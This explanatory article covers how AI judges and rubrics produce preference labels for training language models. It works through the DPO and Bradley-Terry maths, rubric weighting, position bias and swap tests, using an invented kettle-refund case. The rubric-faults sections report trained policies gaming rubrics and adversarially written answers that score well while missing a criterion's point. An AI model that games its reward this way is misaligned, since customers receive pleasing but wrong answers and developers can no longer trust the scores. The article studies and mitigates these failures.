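# AI juries as a source of training labels: how preference data are selected, and how judges' shortcuts become model behaviour

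## How preference labels train a language model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them late in training, once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. The labels help them train for qualities such as tone, clarity and helpfulness, which are very hard to express as a formula. The method relies on a common-sense point made in the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. At first people compared the answers, but now another language model, called a judge, often does.

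In an invented example, a shop accepts returns for 30 days. On day 44, a customer asks the shop's support assistant, a language model, for a refund on a working kettle. The assistant drafts two answers. Answer A says in two sentences that the return period ended two weeks ago, so the shop cannot refund the purchase. Answer B runs to three paragraphs. It thanks the customer, sympathises at length, and promises the money back within five working days, a promise the shop's rules forbid. Answer A is correct, but Answer B is much nicer to read.

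Training a shop's customer-service assistant on preference labels follows a fairly standard process. The developer gives a customer's message twice to the model in training, called the policy, with some randomness so that it produces two different answers. A judge, or a jury of judges whose verdicts the developer combines, reads the message and both answers, often with a rubric of written criteria, and picks one. A filter then drops comparisons whose verdicts seem unreliable, or sends them to a human reviewer. In each remaining comparison, the winner is labelled "chosen" and the loser "rejected", and together they form a preference pair. Training on thousands of these pairs shifts the policy towards answers like the chosen ones. The shop then deploys the policy to answer new customer messages that no judge has seen. Once a chosen answer has passed the filter, no later step checks it against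 the shop's refund rules.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline much like this, built with openly available models. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) wrote both answers to each prompt. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the answers 32 times, with their order shuffled at random, and the majority decided the label. The researchers discarded ties (754 of 105,882 pairs on their helpfulness task) and trained other small models on the rest.

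### What training does with a pair

The simplest way to use a label is to train the policy to imitate the winning answer, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. They adjust the policy's parameters to make that answer more probable, word by word, when the policy is given the prompt. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is −log π(y_w | x), where π(y_w | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the winning answer y_w after the prompt x. The losing answer is not used, so the policy gets no signal about what was wrong with that answer.

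A reward model uses both answers. It is a separate network that gives any answer a score, and developers fit it to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, because only the difference enters the formula.

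Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible by minimising the loss −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the label on the refund pair is A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores barely need to move. If the label is B, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient on the scores is about 2.7 times as large (0.73 against 0.27). So when the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label changes the scores more than a right one would.

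In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those it learned from. The penalty also helps to stop the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer to every prompt.

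Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same penalised objective. For any reward r, the policy that best satisfies that objective has a known form, and one can turn the equation round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

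The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every answer the model could possibly give, which is far too expensive to compute. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. It is identical for A and B, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What is left is a loss that developers can compute directly from the policy:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

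The symbols are these:

- D is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
- x is the prompt, here the customer's message; y_w is the chosen answer (w for "wins") and y_l the rejected one (l for "loses").
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with its adjustable parameters θ, gives to answer y.
- π_ref is the reference, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage.
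- s(y) is the shift in answer y's log-probability since training began: positive if the answer has become more likely than under the reference, negative if less.
- β sets how strongly the method holds the policy near the reference. Banerjee and colleagues used 0.1.
- σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry formula.

At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose A is labelled "chosen", and training has made A 148 times as probable as it was under the reference and B 148 times less probable. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so s is 5 for A and −5 for B. With β at 0.1, the input to the sigmoid is 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1, and the output is again 0.73. Factors of that size are less extreme than they look, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small changes to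 each word multiply.

Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The weighting also means that, as in the reward model, a mistaken label has more effect for as long as the policy disagrees with it. None of these losses includes a term for the refund rules or for who supplied the label.

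### From human comparisons to AI labels

The best-known early recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the one OpenAI used to build InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI taught the model to answer questions, trained a reward model on human comparisons, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. The RLHF Book treats this recipe as the canonical version.

Later the same year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced some of the human labelling at the AI company Anthropic with labelling by a language model. People still labelled which answer was more helpful. For harmlessness, the model read each pair as a multiple-choice question and picked the answer that better fitted a written principle from a list of about ten. Training on human feedback usually took tens of thousands of labels, and changing the objective meant collecting new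 ones. With written principles, developers could edit the list instead. Bai and colleagues also warned that automating these decisions could obscure them.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared human and AI labels directly, which the previous experiment did not. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLHF uses human feedback instead. The researchers used the probabilities the judge gave to the words "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, rather than asking it for a single verdict. They then trained the reward model to predict 0.6 for that pair. Lee and colleagues point out that this amounts to distillation, training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

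Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from a baseline without preference training 71% of the time. The figure for the policy trained on human labels was 73%, a difference within statistical error. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-labelled policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled policy. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, which may have raised their scores, but both still beat it after a correction for length. These results are good evidence that AI labels can work, though they cover only a few fairly ordinary tasks, and people did the final grading.

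Cost also drove much of the shift from human to AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI one costs under one cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 per human pair, based on the reported crowdworker bill of an earlier project, and one to two cents per synthetic pair, even with 32 votes on each. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones on the helpfulness task. AI labelling is also faster, since a judge can label a new batch as soon as the policy has written it, while human preference data typically arrives in weekly batches under a contract.

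In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain from synthetic pairs came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which performance levelled off or dipped. Human pairs overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of three models, but only at a budget of $13,000, and never did so on summarisation. Another language model graded the results, so some of the synthetic pairs' lead could come from preferences shared by the labelling and grading models.

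AI labels are routine in training today, but their share of preference data is hard to determine. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, call human or AI feedback "the predominant training paradigm" wherever no program can check an answer outright, which covers most of what a support assistant writes. Lambert says of AI feedback that "eventually it became the default", but he acknowledges in his book that outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models. He adds that the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

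### Random and systematic error

All labellers make mistakes, and the effect on training depends on whether those mistakes follow a pattern. Random errors have no consistent direction, as when a labeller misreads the date on one refund pair and clicks the wrong button on another. A systematic error favours the same kind of answer whenever a particular feature appears. For example, a judge that favours warm, generous-sounding answers will pick B in the kettle case and make the same mistake for the next customer with a late return.

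Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose careful people would choose the correct answer in 90% of pairs like the kettle one. A careless labeller who reverses one verdict in five, regardless of content, will choose it 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The gap between the answers' Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but the correct answer still scores higher. The developer must pay for more labels to measure the smaller gap reliably, but more labels do solve the problem. Now suppose a judge that favours generous answers chooses the correct one only 30% of the time. The gap becomes −0.85, so the answer promising a forbidden refund scores higher. Collecting a hundred times as many labels from that judge would only make the estimate of this wrong gap more precise.

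*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias formally. For each prompt and pair of answers, a person prefers the first answer with probability g and the AI judge picks it with probability g̃, and the labels are biased wherever the two differ. By this definition the careless labeller is biased too, because 0.74 differs from 0.90. But his errors ignore the content of the answers, so they don't change which answer ranks higher. The dangerous errors follow a feature of the text that a model can learn. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the move to AI labels as replacing the human probability with an AI stand-in, which leaves open how much the stand-in's bias affects what the model learns.

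Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. This is only a useful first guess, since people have systematic habits too. One human dataset that Banerjee and colleagues tested infers preferences from Reddit votes, and a comment can get votes because it is funny or because many people see it. Models trained on this dataset performed worse than the untrained baseline in all three model families.

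The "low noise" half of the rule is easy to confirm. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes per pair, and on average 91.9% matched the majority on helpfulness and 88.1% on summarisation. Repeated votes average out a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones, and Banerjee and colleagues warn that such consistency does not show that a judge reflects human preferences. To test that, two of the paper's authors labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two agreed with each other 80% of the time. This test used gpt-oss-20b, which graded the finished policies, rather than Qwen-3-32B, which had supplied the labels.

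## Ranking answers with a rubric

A judge's prompt can include more than the customer's message and the two drafts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists a rubric as one possible addition, and some developers also include a reference answer that an expert or a stronger model wrote earlier. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to judge, using records that contain the task, the reference, both answers and the rubric, followed by the judge's reasoning and verdict.

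In the kettle case, the judge has no basis for marking Answer B's promise as false unless the rubric, the reference or some other part of the prompt includes the 30-day limit.

### Scoring, comparing and ranking

Judging takes three main forms, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise. A pointwise judge sees one answer and gives it a score. A pairwise judge sees two and picks one, and a listwise judge puts a whole set in order. The number of calls to the judge grows very differently:

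| Format | Calls for n answers | Calls for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer once | n | 16 |
| Check each answer against k criteria, one call per criterion | n × k | 128 if k = 8 |
| Compare every pair once | n(n − 1)/2 | 120 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | n(n − 1) | 240 |
| Rank the whole list | 1 | 1 |

The judge in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks all the criteria in a single call, which would reduce the 128 calls to 16. Comparing takes fewer calls than scoring when there are only two answers (one instead of two), but far more on larger sets. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports 2,400 calls for rating chat exchanges one at a time and 32,000 for comparing them. The individual ratings needed a carefully defined scale, and they clustered between 5 and 7 out of 10 unless the prompt discouraged it.

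When a judge gives several answers the same score, the scores can't show which is best. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge with a scale of 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values. Any two answers tied 67% of the time, and among four answers the best one tied with at least one other 99% of the time. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs and could answer A, B or tie, it almost always chose A or B, and its choices recovered differences that the scores had hidden.

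But a judge can also pick a winner when two answers are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, which scored pairs of answers on a 10-point scale. The average gap was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, neither statistically significant. When asked to compare the same answers, both models still named winners, and where the scores were nearly equal they often changed their verdicts when asked again. So a comparison can reveal a difference too small for a coarse scale, or produce a verdict when there is almost no difference. Repeating the comparison, as Banerjee and colleagues did 32 times per pair, helps to distinguish these cases.

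The format therefore affects which labels a developer gets. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) tested three judges in five formats and found that the number of ties depended on the format, not the judge. In both comparative formats, the judges also favoured the answer in one slot of the prompt, by an amount that varied with the judge. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked judges under pointwise and pairwise formats and found a correlation of 0.81 between the two rankings, so a judge that ranks high in one format usually, but not always, ranks high in the other.

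### Weights decide the winner

With a rubric, developers usually turn the judge's findings into one number by a weighted sum:

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here y is the answer, k is the number of criteria, and w_i is the weight of criterion i. The judge sets s_i(y) to 1 if the answer meets criterion i and to 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so answers to a prompt with twelve criteria do not automatically score higher than answers to a prompt with five.

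Here is an invented rubric for the kettle, with two sets of weights:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Weight, accuracy first | Weight, tone first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States correctly that the 30-day return period has ended | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Acknowledges the customer's disappointment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Tells the customer what happens next | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With accuracy first, A scores 5/8 and B scores 3/8. With tone first, A drops to 2/8 and B rises to 6/8. The judge's findings, including B's factual error, are the same in both cases, but the preferred answer in the training label changes from A to B.

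*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the underlying weakness of a sum, which is that an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up for the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One defence is to add a criterion with a negative weight. Suppose the tone-first rubric gains the criterion "promises something the shop's rules forbid", worth −5. That paper's version of the formula counts only positive weights in the denominator, so B falls to (6 − 5)/8, or 0.13, and A wins with 0.25. A penalty of −3 would have left B ahead, so the developer still has to choose the right weight.

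Judges also have their own priorities when they are given no weights. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked a winner and, in separate calls, decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or specificity. Across all pairs, judges agreed with one another on the winner 74.0% of the time and on which answer had more of an attribute 88.2% of the time. The study then isolated 11,524 disputed pairs, on which at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict had chosen the less popular answer. On these pairs, agreement on the winner was only 49.8%, as expected from how the pairs were selected, but agreement on attributes was still 84.3%.

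For one disputed pair of home-workout answers, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 whose view of insightfulness did not depend on the order in which the answers were shown found the first more insightful. The judges saw much the same differences but disagreed about how much they mattered.

Cao and colleagues measured those priorities by finding the attribute weights that best predicted each judge's choices. Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed considerably between judges. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, gave empathy more weight than correctness. A judge with those weights could identify the refund promise as false and still choose B.

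When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, but this figure excludes two judges with severe position bias (with all 21 judges it is 83.6%). It also counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Agreement was just 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on the correctness of the final answer, the attributes that matter most for a refund. Coin tosses would give 50%. Different priorities explain a good part of the disagreement between judges, but on questions of fact some judges are wrong.

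Fitted weights can also correct a judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute findings but fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. For four judges, they also put the six most important attributes into the prompt as a rubric. Reweighting the same six attributes did better for three of the four judges and equally well for the other. With a rubric in the prompt, the weight of each criterion still depends on the judge. A developer who wants accuracy to come first is therefore safer collecting the findings separately and calculating the weighted total outside the judge.

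### Who writes the criteria

Experts write the most trusted rubrics, but this is expensive. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. It is cheaper to have a language model write a rubric for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Using a reference answer to each question, OpenAI models wrote between seven and eight criteria on average, each marked essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

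A developer can also write one fixed rubric for all prompts, like the list of principles in *Constitutional AI*. One document is much easier to review than 40,000, but any mistake in it affects every label. Its criteria can also be too generic. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with a single list of criteria such as "response is concise", it did worse than with rubrics written for each question, because the list missed what particular questions required. A fixed rubric suits a shop better than it suits most developers, because the same return rules apply to thousands of the shop's messages and the rubric can state them outright.

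*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions given to a model for writing rubrics. Each criterion should be a yes-or-no question about a single aspect of the answer, with a weight from 1 to 3. No two should punish the same error. Roughly half should fail, since a criterion that every answer meets does not help rank them. Each must also contain the facts needed to check it, as in "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "mentions the capital of Canada". A judge that has never seen the shop's rules could not check "gives correct refund information".

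### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers can use rubric scores to determine which answer in a pair gets the label "chosen", or skip the pairs and use the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored them using that question's rubric. The training algorithm then made the policy more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average of the 16.

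The researchers tried the weighted sum, with weights from 1.0 for essential criteria down to 0.3 for optional ones. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of 10, which worked best. Compared with a mark out of 10 given without a rubric, this improved the policy's HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect that model's grading biases. The science test is better evidence because its answers are fixed.

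This result seems to conflict with the advice to do the sum outside the judge, but Gunjal and colleagues chose their weights by hand, while Cao and colleagues fitted theirs to labels. Removing the importance labels from the medical rubrics made little difference either (38.8% on HealthBench without them, 37.2% with them). Weights only change the winner when criteria favour different answers, as they do for the kettle, and such conflicts may be less common in medical questions.

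A further comparison, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The trained policy scored 23.9% with neither, 31.7% with only a reference answer, and 32.0% with only a model-written rubric. With a rubric that a model wrote after seeing the reference answer, it scored 35.9%, about level with the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. So a model can write the criteria in place of an expert if someone supplies a good answer to work from, which for a shop could be a correct reply from an experienced agent.

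Zhang and colleagues ask which scoring errors do the most damage in this kind of training. They start from the penalised objective that also underlies DPO. Its best policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training thus multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the multiplier for an answer that scores 1 is 148 times the multiplier for an answer that scores 0.5. Scoring mistakes therefore matter mainly among the highest-scoring answers, because the trained policy almost never writes the poor ones.

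The researchers confirmed this by calculating the outcome for different patterns of error. A reward that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the ideal result once the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. A reward that reversed the order at the top could look acceptable early on, but the policy's quality collapsed as training moved it further from that point.

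This is a problem for rubrics because two good answers often meet all the same criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues therefore refined each rubric in rounds. They scored a pool of answers from strong models, took the top two, and had GPT-4.1 find a difference between them and write it into the rubric. For one patient with serious symptoms, two excellent answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one met.

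Each policy's win rate was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred its answer to one from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. On health questions, the policy trained with first-draft rubrics won 21.7% of the time, less than a policy trained to imitate good answers (25.8%). Four rounds of refining the rubrics on a varied pool raised the figure to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Using the same model for both was meant to rule out differences in preference between the rubric writer and the judge, but it probably inflates the win rates. However, the policy's HealthBench score, which uses criteria written by clinicians, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. Training on the refined rubrics could run for longer before quality began to fall.

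Even so, the refined rubrics were not very accurate at comparing strong answers. They matched GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of those pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. On pairs of weaker answers, they matched it 69.8% of the time.

### Faults in the criteria

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric as a measurement specification. A judge becomes a different measuring instrument, in their view, when its rubric changes, and developers should test each combination of judge and rubric. In their opening example, the rubric only says "helpful, factual, and clear", and a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the real one is 30 days.

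The simplest fault is a missing criterion. Without the accuracy row, the kettle rubric gives Answer B a perfect score and Answer A zero, and a reader could not tell from the scores that anything is wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same effect in a trained policy. The policy beat its starting model on the rubric, but lost to it when equally capable judges compared their answers without the rubric. A better judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because even a judge that applies every criterion correctly cannot give credit for relevance or conciseness if the rubric leaves them out.

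Other criteria are easy to meet in form only. Answer B tells the customer what happens next, but the refund it describes will never arrive. Roy and colleagues measured how easily this happens. For each criterion, one model wrote 500 answers meant to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. A judge scored them out of 10, and a third model checked whether those with 7 or more were exploits. The attack succeeded 46.4% of the time against the researchers' initial rubrics, which were derived from human preferences. Human annotators confirmed only about 73% of the exploits the third model flagged, so the true rate is probably lower.

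Agreement between judges did little to reveal this weakness, since several judges can interpret a vague criterion in the same loose way. Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods, using a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. With rubrics from a method called Inverse CAI, agreement was 0.56 and the attack worked 52% of the time. Agreement was only 0.32 with rubrics from another method, Auto-Rubric, but the attack worked less often, 30% of the time.

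Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose someone replaces "acknowledges the customer's disappointment" in the accuracy-first rubric with four items: thanks the customer, apologises, expresses sympathy, and sounds friendly. Each has a weight of 1, so none looks important beside accuracy at 5. But if B meets all four and A meets none, B now wins by 6/11 to 5/11. Roy and colleagues check for such overlap by working out how many independent qualities a rubric's scores measure. On one dataset, Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria measured 10 independent qualities, and their own 20 measured 15.

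The best argument for rubrics is that written criteria let a developer find faults like these. A bare verdict for B gives a reviewer nothing to correct, but with a rubric the reviewer can see that B failed on accuracy and won on tone, change a weight, and recompute every label from the stored findings without calling the judge again. In their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) add that explicit criteria let different evaluators apply the same standard. Even with a rubric, though, a judge's verdicts can vary between runs. When Roy and colleagues ran one judge five times on each pair, the runs disagreed on 14% to 38% of pairs, depending on where the rubric came from.

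Repairing a rubric helps. When Roy and colleagues rewrote weak criteria with clauses that cap the score or state what not to reward, the attack's success rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs a rubric before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises it as the policy learns.

Roy and colleagues also dropped criteria that did not favour the answers people preferred, which raised the judges' accuracy at predicting those preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. But they caution that their method does not suit rules that should override preferences. The 30-day limit is such a rule. Many customers would prefer Answer B, so a rubric fitted to their choices could reward the forbidden refund.

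## Asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped

A pairwise prompt has to put one answer before the other, and the order alone can change the verdict. A judge might, for example, pick whichever answer comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of AI judges, called this position bias and found that most judges at the time favoured the first answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that GPT-4 tended to favour the first position, but ChatGPT tended to favour the second.

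The standard check is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time and changing nothing else. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the developer accepts the verdict. If not, the developer can call the pair a tie, drop it, or send it to a human reviewer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders and counts every other result as a tie. The developer can also average the judge's probabilities from the two orders. If a judge gives A a 0.9 chance of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, which can serve as a soft label.

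### A thousand pairs

In a hypothetical case, a developer has two versions of the shop's assistant answer the same 1,000 customer messages, and the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders.

| Pick when the new answer is first | Pick when the old answer is first | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (new) | Second (new) | 350 | New answer wins |
| Second (old) | First (old) | 350 | Old answer wins |
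| First (new) | First (old) | 220 | Depends on order |
| Second (old) | Second (new) | 80 | Depends on order |

The judge picks the same answer in both orders in 700 of 1,000 pairs, so its consistency is 70%. Those 700 verdicts are split evenly between the two versions, so the judge has no overall preference for either.

If the developer had asked only once per pair, always with the new answer first, the new version would have won 570 to 430. Order alone would have produced that lead of 140, by giving the new version 220 wins and the old version 80. If the old answer had always come first, the old version would have won by the same margin.

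Tossing a coin for the order of each pair removes the lead, because the 300 order-dependent pairs then split 150 to 150, give or take about nine. The labels don't become more accurate, though. Suppose the new answer is better in half of the 220 pairs and half of the 80. With a fixed order, 150 labels are wrong, with 110 favouring the new version and 40 the old. With a random order, about 150 are still wrong, but around 75 favour each version. Random order turns position bias into noise, which more data can overcome, as it can the careless labeller's errors.

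Always showing the answers from one source first produces a systematic error instead. A preference pair contains only the prompt and the two texts, so the policy cannot learn to "come first", but it can learn any other trait that sets the first-shown answers apart. If the new version opens every reply with an apology, the 140 extra wins all go to apologetic replies. The same can happen when one slot always holds a stronger model's draft or a human agent's reply. The risk is smaller when both drafts come from one policy and were generated with the same settings.

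Fixed orders also distort tests of the judges themselves. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe a standard way of loading RewardBench, a collection of chosen and rejected answers, that puts every chosen answer first. A judge that always replied "first" would get a perfect score. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested judges on 500 pairs with human preference labels, putting the better answer first and then swapping each pair. In the first order, the small model Qwen3-8B scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, by 86.4% to 78.4%. After the swap, Qwen3-8B lost 45.8% of its correct verdicts and DeepSeek-R1 lost 7.9%, so Qwen3-8B was right in both orders on only about 47% of pairs, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

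### How often current judges change their verdict

Norman and colleagues ran the swap test on 17 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. They used MT-Bench, which has ordinary chat questions, and JudgeBench, whose harder questions have objectively correct answers. They repeated each comparison three to five times. The table shows some of their results.

| Judge | Repeats matching the majority, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
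|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.2% | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.5% | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The best judges now change very few verdicts, but the cheap models attractive for bulk labelling often change more than a third on hard questions. Norman and colleagues suppressed the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so those models might do better with reasoning switched on. Results from Zhou and colleagues also suggest that reasoning helps. Three models with strong reasoning (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each lost less than 10% of their correct verdicts, while Kimi-K2, a large model without strong reasoning, lost 25.4%.

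The paper by Norman and colleagues also reports how far each judge leans towards one slot, measured as the gap between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. The invented judge would score 0.07, since it picks the first answer 57% of the time. The published values run from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, but they are hard to interpret, and the shares of changed verdicts in the table are a safer guide. If a judge never declares a tie, its lean can be at most half the share of its verdicts that change, yet for Qwen 3 8B the published lean is about equal to the whole share.

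Position bias also depends heavily on the task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset of long answers, about six times its rate on MT-Bench. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertising, the error after swapping averaged 31.4% across eight judges and was 24.4% for the steadiest judge.

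The slot a judge favours can even change from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the first answer won most of GPT-4o-mini's repeated votes on 21 of 29 questions. But when the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked the second slot in both orders 273 times and the first slot in both orders only 27 times. A developer therefore cannot measure a judge's position bias on one task and apply the same correction to every other task, because the correction could make the bias worse.

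### Close pairs

The closer two answers are in quality, the more their order matters. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14.3% and 43.6%.

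The hard version resembles preference labelling because the shop's two drafts also come from one model. These figures include random variation as well as position bias, since the researchers ran the judges at their default settings. People were inconsistent too, at 14.5% on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones, but Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so some of their inconsistency is ordinary disagreement. For AI judges, writing one rubric per question and applying it to every pair reduced inconsistency by 16.1%.

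Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers worry too much about these close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.1 gives the better answer only a 52.5% chance of winning, so we learn little about the judge from a changed verdict. With a difference of 3, the better answer should win 95% of the time, and a changed verdict is strong evidence of a mistake. They had six small judges rank 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality, and compared the results with human ratings. The judges' consistency on pairs that people rated far apart predicted how well they recovered the human ranking (a correlation of 0.90 over 12 combinations of judge and dataset), while their consistency on close pairs hardly predicted it (0.25, not statistically significant).

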